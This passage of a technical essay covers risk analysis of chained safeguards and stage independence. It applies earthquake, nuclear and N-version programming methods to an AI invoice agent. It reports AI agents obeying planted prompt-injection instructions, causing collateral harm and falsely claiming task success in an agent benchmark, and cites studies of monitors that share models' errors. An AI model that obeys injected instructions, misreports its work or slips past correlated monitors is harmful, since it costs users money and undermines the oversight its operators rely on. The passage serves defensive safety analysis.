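Frequent small updates are harder to handle. A company that changes a few words in the agent's prompt every week may never trigger a retest under the table's rules, yet after a year it may be running a substantially different system. Srivastava's rules don't track how small changes add up, and he leaves each company to set a limit on the total change it will accept before retesting.

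## What it means for stages to be independent

Srivastava's rules let the invoice company replace its reviewers without repeating its tests of the model. This assumes that the reviewers don't affect how the agent behaves. Analysts would usually call the two stages "independent", but they use this word for at least four different claims, and a system can satisfy one while violating another.

| Name | Claim | In symbols |
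|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | The hazard affects the damage only through the response | P(d \| r, h) = P(d \| r) |
| Separability | Changing one stage leaves the other stages' probabilities alone | P(r \| h) is the same under a and a′, two versions of some other stage |
| Independent safeguards | One safeguard's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely | P(f₁, f₂) = P(f₁) × P(f₂) |
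| Independent hazards | Meeting one hazard doesn't change how well the system copes with another | P(s \| h₁, h₂) = P(s \| h₁) × P(s \| h₂) |

In the table, f₁ and f₂ are the failures of two safeguards against the same unsafe response, and s means that the system has responded safely to every hazard it has encountered. h can stand for the kind of hazard as well as its presence.

### The invoice example completed

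Ninety percent of the instructions planted in the company's inbox are crude requests to pay odd amounts to unfamiliar payees. The agent obeys 1% of these, and 5% of the resulting payments get through the checks. The other 10% of the instructions imitate a real supplier's name and usual amounts. The agent obeys 41% of these, and 60% of the resulting payments get through.

| Per million messages | Crude | Crafted | All |
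|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share the agent obeys | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Wrong payments | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Share that get through | 5% | 60% | 50.1% |
| Losses | 0.45 | 24.6 | 25.05 |

The agent still obeys 5% of planted instructions on average, so the first two factors of the original calculation were right. But the company loses about 25 payments per million messages instead of 5.25. At $4,000 each, that is about $100,000 instead of $21,000.

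The error came from the seeded test. The testers copied the mix of hazards in the inbox, so of every 100 wrong payments they invented, 90 looked like the result of a crude instruction and 10 like the result of a crafted one. On average, 4.5 of the 90 and 6 of the 10 got through, which gave 10.5%. But the agent ignores nearly all the crude instructions, so 41 of its own 50 wrong payments come from crafted ones.

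The chain rule gives the right answer once the last factor comes from real unsafe responses:

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.501 = 0.00002505

If testers put the agent's 50 actual wrong payments into the review queue, about 25 should get through. Even this small sample would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%, which rules out 10.5%. They could also keep their invented payments, score the two kinds separately, and weight the scores by 9 and 41 instead of 90 and 10.

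A formula shows how far wrong the original product was. For each planted instruction, let p be the probability that the agent obeys it and q the probability that the resulting payment would get through. Then

average of (p × q) = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

The covariance measures how much p and q rise and fall together. In this example it is 0.0198, which adds 19.8 losses per thousand planted instructions to the 5.25 in the original estimate. If the checks were better at catching crafted payments than crude ones, the covariance would be negative and the original estimate would be too high.

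Conditional independence fails here because a wrong payment has a 5% chance of getting through if it came from a crude instruction and a 60% chance if it came from a crafted one. But the failure depends on how the analyst describes the response. If the checks use only the payment record, the analyst can restore conditional independence by replacing "a wrong payment" with "a wrong payment of a usual amount to a lookalike supplier", because that description contains everything that affects the checks. Conditional independence holds in earthquake engineering for the same reason when the measure passed between two stages is sufficient. It would fail again here if reviewers opened the original message, because a persuasive message might convince a reviewer as well as the agent.

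### Changing one stage

Suppose the company buys a filter that deletes every crude instruction before the agent reads it. Planted instructions fall from 1,000 per million messages to 100, but the company still loses 24.6 payments because all the crafted instructions remain. An analyst who kept the other two factors at 5% and 50.1% would have predicted about 2.5 losses, a 90% reduction. The agent now obeys 41% of the planted instructions, and 60% of its wrong payments get through, although nobody has changed the agent or the checks.

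Separability would hold if the filter removed 90% of each kind. The mix would stay the same, so the other factors would too, and the prediction of 2.5 would be correct. Conditional independence would still fail, because crafted payments would get through more often than crude ones.

Conversely, an analyst who has confirmed conditional independence can't assume that the old factors will still be accurate after a change. Suppose the checks let through half of all wrong payments, whichever kind of instruction caused them. Conditional independence then holds, and the company loses 25 payments per million messages. With the filter that removes only crude instructions, the old factors again predict 2.5 losses per million, but the true number is 20.5.

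A safeguard can also affect an earlier stage. Srivastava notes that a control may change the probability of failure as well as whether a failure leads to harm. For example, if the payment system marks a blocked invoice as "unpaid", the agent may find the message the next day and try again. A stricter check would then make the agent encounter planted instructions more often. This can happen without anyone deliberately adapting, though attackers, staff and some AI systems do adapt.

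### Two safeguards and the Fréchet bounds

Two safeguards can fail independently if one of them checks cases at random. Suppose a clerk misses 10% of wrong payments. The company also selects 80% of all payments at random and phones the supplier about each one. A call always exposes a wrong payment, so the phone checks miss the 20% of wrong payments that aren't selected. The clerk doesn't know which payments will be selected, and the selection doesn't depend on how convincing a payment looks, so 10% × 20%, or 2%, of wrong payments get past both safeguards.

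Now suppose a computer program replaces the phone calls and also misses 20%. The program and the clerk both compare the account number with the company's supplier list. If a fraudster has altered the list, both will approve the payment, so the company can no longer multiply the two percentages.

The separate percentages still limit how often both can fail, to Srivastava's range of 0% to 10%. The lower figure applies if the program catches every payment that the clerk misses, and the upper figure if it misses all of them too. The general rule, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, is

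max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(f₁, f₂) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure probabilities. The lower bound rises above zero only when the safeguards are so poor that they must overlap. If one misses 70% and the other 50%, for instance, both must miss at least 20%.

The upper bound depends only on the best safeguard, so adding more safeguards of the same quality doesn't lower it. Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1%, but without evidence of independence the upper bound stays at 10%. Srivastava recommends using the bounds unless somebody has demonstrated independence.

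A worked example from industry shows how much this choice can matter. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, applies layer of protection analysis to a driverless vehicle in a factory. Chambers is a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, but the presentation does not necessarily reflect the agency's policy. In one scenario, conditions in the factory gradually change, and the vehicle makes a dangerous navigation error 0.1 times a year. Four safeguards could prevent a collision:

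| Safeguard | Probability of failure | Possible dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects abnormal behaviour | 1 in 10 | May have similar training data to the navigation AI |
| Remote override by an operator | 1 in 10 | The operator may be tired or slow |
| Separate collision avoidance using LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light | 1 in 100 | Uses a different sensor and software design |
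| Emergency stop button | 1 in 10 | Works without the AI but needs an operator |

Multiplying all the figures gives an estimate of one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. But the worksheet gives the detection software full credit, even though it lists a possible overlap in training data. The change in conditions that disrupted the navigation AI might disrupt the detector too. Without credit for the detector, the estimate only just meets the target. If the override and the stop button also rely on the same tired operator, the company should count only one of them, and the estimate rises to one in 10,000 years. The Fréchet upper bound on the probability that all four safeguards fail together is 1 in 100, which would mean one collision in 1,000 years.

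Chambers also concludes that companies using AI cannot assume their protection layers are independent. The gap between one in 1,000 and one in a million years shows how much the favourable result depends on that assumption.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

An altered supplier list that misleads both a clerk and a program is a common cause. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such causes matter because they can defeat redundancy, the practice of installing several components to do one job.

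The simplest way to put a number on common causes is the beta-factor model, which a handbook for the NRC's risk analysts describes. It divides a component's failure probability Q into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures that affect only one component, and the second covers failures that affect every component in the group at once. If β is 10%, one failure in ten has a cause that disables the whole group. For a group of n safeguards, the probability that all of them fail is then approximately

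((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ

The table applies this to safeguards that each miss 10% of wrong payments.

| β | Two safeguards both miss | Three safeguards all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.07% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Raising β from 0% to 100% moves the result from independence to the Fréchet upper bound. The model doesn't cover safeguards that make up for each other's weaknesses, which would do better than independent ones. Even with β at 10%, adding a third safeguard cuts the share of missed payments only from 1.81% to 1.07%, because it doesn't address the shared causes. Halving β would lower the figure for three safeguards to about 0.6%, a larger reduction than any number of extra safeguards could achieve.

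The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always disables the entire group. Suppose when one of three pumps fails, it fails alone 95% of the time, together with one other pump 3% of the time, and together with both 2% of the time. The beta-factor model treats the last two cases alike and sets β to 5%. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, the model estimates that a common cause disables all three pumps 1 time in 2,000, but the correct figure is 1 in 5,000. The NRC's models avoid this error by using a separate fraction for each number of components that fail together.

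Reactor analysts can estimate these fractions from records. The NRC counts 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021. In a preliminary review, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. The handbook therefore tells analysts to multiply the usual common-cause fractions by 0.1 when the components are in separate units, until research provides better figures.

Analysts are supposed to group components that share operating conditions, an environment, a design or manufacturer, or maintenance. But components that look different can still have a part in common. The Sequoyah plant in Tennessee had both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps so that one problem wouldn't stop both types, but in 1998 the packing that seals a pump's shaft failed in both. The handbook advises against modelling such shared parts explicitly, because the data are too limited, and treats them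 as a source of uncertainty instead.

A language model can be a shared part of this kind. If the invoice agent and the program that monitors it use the same model, a phrase that misleads one may mislead the other. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that flaws in an AI system's training data or model affect all its functions, however good the individual parts are. The paper has no data on how often this happens. The invoice company could estimate β for its own safeguards by running them together on the same seeded payments.

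Sometimes the dependence is total. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly independent checks on data from a satellite catalogue. Both checks imported the same table of status codes, so they could never disagree about what a code meant. The researchers had guessed the meanings from the data. They found their mistakes only on a second pass, made because the results "felt thin", when they read the catalogue's own definitions. A third check using the same table would not have found them.

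### Why separately written programs fail together

Safeguards can fail together even if they have no part in common. In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable through N-version programming, which meant having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If the programs failed independently, a majority would rarely be wrong at the same time.

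Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this hope was unrealistic. They imagined choosing programs at random from all those that programmers might write to the same specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so for any one input the failures are independent. The average over all inputs is

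P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs almost always differ in difficulty, so two randomly chosen programs will on average fail together more often than independent failures would.

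Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If each condition applies half the time, each coin lands tails 50% of the time. If the coins were independent overall, both would land tails 25% of the time, but they actually do so 26% of the time (half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6²).

For reliable software, the difference can be much larger. Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, but half fail on each input in the remaining 1%. The average failure rate is then 0.5%. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times as often, so a low failure rate is not evidence of independence.

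Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a voting system would need. Little data was available, so they used a hypothetical distribution of difficulty, with an average failure rate of 1 in 5,000 and at most 10% of programs failing on any one input. Five programs voting together would then be about 100 times as reliable as one, compared with more than 100,000 times if their failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five needed under independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 inputs on which at least two failed, against about 115 expected under independence.

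Voting can even make errors more likely. If 60% of programs fail on a particular input, a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs is wrong about 65% of the time, and adding more programs pushes that figure towards 100%.

The result is an average over many possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair may do better. Two programs might fail on entirely different inputs, which would put them at the lower Fréchet bound. Designers can try to make this more likely by using different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs developed in different ways, and finds that this diversity reduces the chance of simultaneous failure. With two methods, the covariance between their difficulties replaces the variance. In the coin example, suppose the second coin has a 60% chance of tails when the first has 40%, and a 40% chance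 when the first has 60%. Both then land tails 24% of the time, less often than if they were independent.

The invoice agent and its checks also spot fraud by different methods, but both have difficulty with crafted instructions. This shared difficulty produces the covariance that made the original estimate nearly five times too low. Such covariance can arise without any connection between the agent and the checks.

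### Several hazards at once

Hazards can be independent in how often they occur or in how they affect the system. Both kinds of independence are plausible if two unrelated fraudsters each send an agent a planted instruction and the agent reads each message in a fresh session. If the agent resists each instruction with probability 95%, independence in how the hazards affect it means that it resists both with probability 0.95², or about 90%.

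If one fraudster sends both messages, they are likely to be of the same kind. If they always are, the agent obeys both with probability 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%, compared with 0.25% for unrelated messages. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in programs.

Two hazards can also combine to produce a response that neither causes alone. One message might ask the agent to note a supplier's new bank account, and another might contain an ordinary-looking invoice from that supplier. A tester who tries each message separately will see no wrong payment, so the independence formula predicts none for the pair, yet the agent may pay the fraudster every time it reads both. R-BED's upper bound, the sum of the losses from each pathway, can also be too low unless the company measures those losses in traffic where the hazards occur together.

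Outside events can also connect the hazard to the safeguards. Perrier notes that one external factor may affect several stages. For example, fraudsters may send half of their planted instructions on the busiest tenth of days, when reviewers are overworked. If the checks miss 30% of wrong payments on those days and 5% on other days, a tester who visits on random days will measure an average miss rate of 7.5%. But 17.5% of the actual wrong payments will get through, assuming the agent is equally easy to fool on all days.

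Sienicki and Sienicki warn that society's ability to control AI and its ability to recover from a catastrophe can be linked in the same way, because both may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure.

### Why expected losses add but joint probabilities may not multiply

Suppose a company has ten subsidiaries, each with its own invoice agent, and each agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000 a year per agent, or $500,000 in total. This total is the same whether or not the agents fail independently. Over 10,000 years, each agent would cause about 100 losses, making 1,000 losses in all, and it makes no difference to the total how many of them fall in the same year. In symbols,

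E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂]

for any two losses with finite averages. The invoice company used the same rule when it added 0.45 losses from crude instructions to 24.6 from crafted ones. But each of those numbers was itself a product of probabilities, and adding them correctly would not have repaired a mistake in the multiplication.

The chance of a disastrous year does depend on how the agents fail. If the ten agents are independent, all of them fail in the same year with probability 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. If they all use one model with one hidden flaw, they might all fail together with probability 1%, at a cost of $50 million. The chance of at least one loss in a year would then fall from 9.6% to 1%. But suppose the company can afford to lose only $10 million in a year. The chance of exceeding that limit is about 1 in 8,800 with independent agents and 1 in 100 with the shared flaw,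 even though the expected loss is the same.

The addition rule also assumes that the company has included every loss. If losing $50 million would bankrupt it, the cost of bankruptcy is an additional loss that occurs only when many agents fail together. To include that cost in the total, the company would have to estimate the probability of joint failure.

For this reason, R-BED requires companies to consider stressed loss as well as expected loss. Stressed loss is the damage in a severe but plausible scenario, such as the failure of a component that many systems share. The analyst doesn't have to assign the scenario a probability. A system with authority to act at scale needs at least one such scenario, even if its expected loss is low. For the ten subsidiaries, the scenario could be a single crafted instruction that reaches all ten agents on the same afternoon. The company would have to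 work out whether it could stop the payments or survive losing the $50 million.

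## How stage independence is tested

To find out whether two stages depend on each other, a tester needs cases that went through both. Separate figures for each stage are not enough. In the example of the two safeguards, the separate figures are consistent with both missing anywhere from 0% to 10% of wrong payments. Earthquake engineers have a standard test for the measure that links their analysis of the shaking to their analysis of the building. Software researchers count how often separately written programs fail on the same input. AI researchers have begun to compare how agents handle hazards one at a time with how they handle the same hazards together.

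### The earthquake test of sufficiency

*Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions* (Luco and Cornell, 2007) gives two requirements for an accurate assessment, sufficiency and efficiency. An intensity measure is sufficient if, among earthquakes with the same value of the measure, the building's response doesn't depend on anything else, such as magnitude or distance. It is efficient if those earthquakes produce similar responses.

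To test sufficiency, engineers run many earthquake recordings through a computer model of the building and fit a line that predicts the logarithm of the drift from the logarithm of the intensity. They then take the residuals, which are the gaps between the actual values and the line, and fit one line that predicts them from magnitude and another that predicts them from distance. If the intensity measure is sufficient, these two lines should be flat.

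Suppose the first line predicts a drift of 1% at a certain peak acceleration. Among recordings with that acceleration, magnitude 7 earthquakes cause an average drift of 1.2%, and magnitude 5.5 earthquakes cause 0.9%. The residuals rise with magnitude, perhaps because larger earthquakes shake the building longer. An engineer who used the first line at a site with mostly large, distant earthquakes would underestimate the drift.

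Engineers judge the slope by its p-value, the probability of getting a slope at least this steep if the true slope were zero. They usually accept the measure as sufficient if the p-value is above 0.05. But a high p-value can also mean there were too few recordings to detect a real slope. The estimated slope and its confidence interval are more useful, because they show how large an error the measure could cause.

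The result also depends on the shape of the first line. Rudman, Tubaldi and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the choice of intensity measure and seismic demand model*, tested 15 measures on a simulated three-storey steel office building. With a straight first line, seven measures failed the distance test on average. The steel yields under strong shaking, so the true relationship bends. With a bent line, only the two measures based on the duration of shaking failed. Most of the failures with the straight line therefore came from its shape, not from missing information about the earthquake.

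The invoice company could run a version of this test on its agent's 50 wrong payments, of which nine came from crude instructions and 41 from crafted ones. The two groups should get past the checks equally often if the response contains all the information that matters. If none of the nine get through and 25 of the 41 do, the company can reject conditional independence, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 600. It could then sort the payments by amount and payee and compare the two groups again within each category. If the difference disappears, adding amount and payee to the description of the response may be enough to make the stages conditionally independent.

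A measure can pass the test for magnitude and distance without being sufficient for everything else. In *Information-Based Relative Sufficiency of Some Alternative Ground Motion Intensity Measures*, Jalayer, Beck and Zareian define a perfectly sufficient measure as one that predicts the response as well as the entire recording does. They doubt that any single number or short list of numbers could do this.

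Jalayer and colleagues therefore compare measures by how many bits of information each gives about the drift. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For a seven-storey hotel in California, peak ground acceleration gave 1.33 bits less on average than spectral acceleration, which is the peak response of a simple oscillator with the same natural period as the building. This first estimate came from only 30 recordings, which were not a random sample of the earthquakes the site could experience, and they warn that it may be too crude. The journal version, *Analyzing the Sufficiency of Alternative Scalar and Vector Intensity Measures* (2012), concludes that measures based on the building's first two modes of vibration were the most informative.

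An engineer who finds one measure inadequate can use a second alongside it. Baker and Cornell (2005) consider magnitude, distance and "epsilon", which measures how much stronger the shaking was than expected for an earthquake of that magnitude at that distance. Each added measure leaves less variation in the residuals but requires more recordings, because the engineer has to learn how the building responds to every combination of values.

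### Comparing the stages with an end-to-end estimate

A more direct check is to compare the staged estimate with one made by running the whole chain without splitting it. Rudman and colleagues did this for the shaking and the building's response. They simulated 100 sets of 1,000 earthquakes and counted how often the top-storey drift exceeded each threshold, weighting each earthquake by how often it would occur. They used this weighted count as the benchmark for staged estimates made from the same simulations, which combined each of the 15 intensity measures with five ways of predicting drift.

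The score for each of the 75 combinations was the largest gap between its probability curve and the benchmark's. The straight-line method generally did worst, and it overestimated the risk of large drifts for every intensity measure. The best method, which was also the simplest, sorted the earthquakes into 50 bins by intensity and counted how many in each bin caused drift above the threshold. It worked best with Arias intensity, which adds up the squared acceleration over the whole earthquake.

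However, counting within bins needs a lot of data. With Arias intensity, it was the most accurate method only when there were at least 700 earthquakes. With 50 earthquakes, it was the least accurate, and a line with a bend in it would have been a better choice.

The benchmark also shows how well the usual tests predict accuracy. Rudman and colleagues used R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Across the 15 measures, efficiency accounted for 79% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 36% for the p-value for magnitude and 11% for the p-value for distance, the two tests of sufficiency. When they removed four plainly bad measures, the figure for efficiency fell to 26%, while the figures for sufficiency rose to 60% and 49%. This suggests that efficiency mostly separated the bad measures from the rest and that sufficiency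 was more helpful for choosing among the good ones, though with only 11 measures left, these figures are imprecise.

The comparison covered one building and used simulated earthquakes. The staged estimates and the benchmark also shared the same model of the building, so comparing them would not reveal an error in that model. When Rudman and colleagues extended the comparison to damage, they used the same fragility curves on both sides. They therefore tested whether intensity adequately summarized the shaking, but not whether drift adequately summarized the building's movement.

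An end-to-end benchmark of the invoice agent would send messages through a copy of the whole system, including the reviewers, and count the payments that get through. With only 25 losses per million ordinary messages, this would take far too long. The company could instead use only messages with planted instructions, in the same mix as in its inbox. The original staged estimate is about 5 losses per 1,000 instructions, but the correct figure is about 25. A run of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal the error, although it would not show which stage caused it.

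### Dependence in the most extreme cases

A measure of hazard intensity can predict ordinary responses well but extreme ones badly. In *Do seismic intensity measures (IMs) measure up?*, Grigoriu (2016) simulated a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Under weak shaking, the correlation between spectral acceleration, a measure of shaking intensity, and the mass's largest movement was almost 1. Under shaking ten times as strong, it was 0.81 across 10,000 samples.

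| Samples with the largest movements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 9,000 | 0.77 |
| 1,200 | 0.64 |
| 600 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 0.34 |

Much of this fall comes from keeping only the largest movements, which narrows the range of values. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is the same everywhere. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.81, the top 1.5% would show a correlation of only about 0.41. The table is therefore weak evidence that strong shaking changes the relationship. But it does show that an overall correlation of 0.81 is a poor guide to how well a measure ranks the worst cases, the ones most likely to destroy a building.

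In his second example, Grigoriu simulated a system that yields and doesn't spring back fully, which is closer to how a damaged building behaves. In 500 samples, spectral acceleration and the largest movement were nearly independent, and large values of one rarely coincided with large values of the other. A fragility curve plotted against spectral acceleration would be almost flat. He concludes that such curves are unsatisfactory for this kind of system and calls the result a significant concern because real structures are even more complicated.

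An uninformative measure doesn't necessarily make the total risk wrong. If an engineer estimates the response from the same mix of earthquakes that the site experiences, the chain rule still gives the right total. In the study by Rudman and colleagues, counting within bins came fairly close to the benchmark with all 15 measures, including those that failed the sufficiency test. The total can be wrong when someone uses a curve from one site at another site with a different mix of earthquakes.

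### Programs and models that fail on the same input

The test for redundant safeguards is whether they fail together more often than their separate failure rates predict. Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of this kind in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on the same one million inputs.

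Suppose each of the 27 versions fails on 1 input in 1,000. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 345 inputs in a million. Chance could move this number up or down by a few dozen, so a count above about 390 would justify rejecting independence at 99% confidence. Knight and Leveson made this kind of comparison using the real failure rates.

In a passage quoted by the newsletter editor Jack Ganssle, Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the software versions failed independently, at the 99% level, but limited the conclusion to the problem they had set. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that the individual versions were extremely reliable. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this combination of reliable versions and dependent failures when a few inputs are much harder than the rest.

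Cost used to discourage further experiments, since 27 versions take about 27 times as much work as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made writing programs cheap enough for people to try again. The test of 48 programs written by AI agents is one of these newer experiments.

Language models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors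 even when they came from different developers.

This figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Which measure matters depends on the safeguard. If three models vote on an answer, the mistakes of two may cancel out if they differ. If two monitors check the same payments, the relevant measure is how often both miss a fraud, regardless of whether they miss it for the same reason.

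Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. They found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model grading other models' answers gave higher scores to models that resembled it. A company that replaces an old monitor with a more capable one may therefore reduce the number of missed payments while increasing the share that the agent and the monitor both get wrong.

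Some safeguards are too new or too abstract for anyone to count how often they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine seven alignment techniques, or methods for getting AI systems to behave as people intend. They list seven conditions that might make a technique fail and consider which techniques each would affect. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one. For example, any two techniques that rely on human raters could both fail when a wrong answer convinces the raters.

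An analysis like this can identify a common cause before that cause does any damage. It can't supply a number for the beta-factor model, because it doesn't estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail under it. Two techniques that share one important condition may be more dangerous to combine than two that share three unlikely ones.

### Four hazards in one agent's environment

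Testers usually study hazards one at a time. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested four hazards in the same tasks, separately and together. The study ran 16 models on 618 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps for things like e-mail, shopping and payments. Each task involved changing something in those apps.

In one task, the user asks the agent to change a payment password to one the user has chosen. The four hazards are:

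- Authority: Michael, who is close to the user, sends an e-mail suggesting a different password. He has no right to change the task.
- Injection: an e-mail that imitates the payment company asks for the new password.
- Boundary: a friend asks the agent to text them the password, which would mean using an app that the task doesn't require.
- Fault: the app returns an error without saying whether the password has changed. The agent should check before trying again.

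Each task has a version with no hazard, a version for each hazard that fits it, and a version with all of those hazards. The instruction and the correct outcome stay the same, so a difference in results comes from the hazards or from chance. Lia and Dipta produced 3,678 versions and ran each one four times with each of thirteen models and once with each of three others, for a total of 202,290 runs. AppWorld's program checked whether the agent had completed the task, and a second program checked for other failures, such as irreversible effects outside the task ("collateral harm") and false claims of success.

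The table gives averages over the 16 models. The prediction for completed tasks is Lia and Dipta's, and the other two predictions are rough calculations from these averages.

| | No hazard | Authority | Injection | Boundary | Fault | All four, if independent | All four, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 69.5% | 37.7% | 62.8% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| Collateral harm | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 3.5% | 30.3% | 20.0% |
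| False claim of success | 27.4% | 59.3% | 30.9% | 28.8% | 39.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% |

When there is no hazard, 98.5% of runs avoid collateral harm. The boundary hazard lowers this to 74.8%, which is 0.76 times the rate without a hazard. Multiplying 98.5% by the corresponding factor for each of the four hazards gives 69.7%. The predicted rate of collateral harm is therefore 30.3%, compared with an observed rate of 20.0%.

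All three results are better than independence predicts. Lia and Dipta also point out that the hazards lower task completion by a total of 67.3 percentage points when tested separately, but by only 38.2 when tested together. That comparison is less informative because a model can't lose more than its completion rate without hazards. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 92.5% of tasks without hazards, but its four separate losses add up to 125.5 points. Multiplying the shares of completed tasks that remain under each hazard avoids this problem.

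Averaging over models can make the rough calculations wrong in either direction, even when the hazards don't interact. Suppose one model fails 40% of the time on hazard A and never on B, and a second model does the opposite. The average failure rate for each hazard is 20%, so multiplying the average success rates (80% × 80%) predicts a 36% failure rate with both hazards present. The actual rate is 40% for each model. If instead one model fails 40% of the time on each hazard and the other never fails, the prediction is still 36%, but the correct average is 32%.

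The completed tasks don't have this problem, because Lia and Dipta made a separate prediction for each model. All 16 models did better than predicted. Multiplying the averages also gives 21.4%, so averaging made no visible difference here. For collateral harm and false claims, the same check would need each model's results for every hazard.

Averaging over tasks has a similar effect, even within a single model. Suppose half of the tasks are fragile, and each of two hazards ruins a fragile task 80% of the time but never ruins a robust one. Each hazard alone leaves 60% of tasks completed, so independence predicts 36% with both. In fact 52% are completed, because all of the robust tasks and 4% of the fragile ones are completed, even though the hazards don't interact within any task. If different hazards often break the same tasks, as Lia and Dipta suggest, this effect could produce most of their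 result.

Four models did better with all four hazards than with the authority hazard alone, which could not happen if hazards only ever made a task harder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 45.6% to 56.0%, and its Claude Opus 5 from 35.4% to 45.8%. The gains for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were smaller, and Gemini's 2.6-point gain could be chance. For the two Claude models, the extra hazards seem to have made the authority hazard less harmful. Several odd requests at once may make an agent more careful, or make it suspect that it is being tested. Researchers can investigate the second possibility by altering the model's evaluation awareness.

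Hazards can also combine to cause new failures. Of the failures in runs with all the hazards, 18.9% didn't appear in any of the matching runs with one hazard. Lia and Dipta treat this as an upper limit on the share caused by interactions, because an agent doesn't behave the same way every time. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 80% of runs with a particular hazard, regardless of which other hazards are present. In 20% of the cases where it makes the mistake in the combined run, it won't make it in the matching single-hazard run, so the failure will wrongly look like the result of an interaction. Comparing pairs of runs of the same single-hazard version would show how many mismatches come from chance alone.

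The results are therefore consistent with some hazards combining to cause new failures, even though the total number of failures is lower than expected under independence. A company that looked only at the total could conclude that testing hazards separately is cautious enough, and miss a rare combination like the invoice agent's two messages, which are harmful only together.

Lia and Dipta also recorded whether each hazard reached the agent, which separates meeting a hazard from responding to it. Injected text reached the agent in an average of 56% of the combined runs. Agents obeyed it in 10.2% of all runs, but in 19.5% of the runs in which they had read it. More capable models read more of the messages, so they met more hazards. Gemini 3.8 Flash read the authority message in 98% of runs, compared with 50% for one of the smaller Qwen models. An analyst who multiplied one model's rate of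 meeting hazards by another's rate of obeying them would get the wrong overall rate.

Lia and Dipta wrote and placed the hazards themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often the four would occur together in ordinary use. Injected text reduced the number of completed tasks by 3.6% when it was in an e-mail and by 24.3% when it was in a text message, although the tasks also differed.

### How many trials a test needs

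Joint failures are rare when each stage is reliable, so testing for them takes many trials. Suppose one safeguard fails 1% of the time and another 5%. If they are independent, both fail in 0.05% of trials, or 5 times in 10,000. Seeing 15 joint failures in 10,000 trials would be strong evidence of dependence, because independent safeguards would produce at least that many only about 1 time in 4,400. Seeing 2 in 1,000 trials would be weak evidence, even though it is also more than expected (four times the expected number), because independent safeguards would produce 2 or more about 9% of the time.

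The next table shows roughly how many trials a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting dependence between these two safeguards, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The numbers apply when the tester already knows each safeguard's separate failure rate.

| True rate of joint failure | Compared with independence | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075% | 1.5 times | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 times | 18,000 |
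| 0.15% | 3 times | 6,000 |
| 1% (the Fréchet upper bound) | 20 times | 300 |

A small test can reveal near-total dependence, such as when two checks read the same altered supplier list. It will usually miss a doubling or tripling of the joint failure rate, which could still matter to a company that relies on the product.

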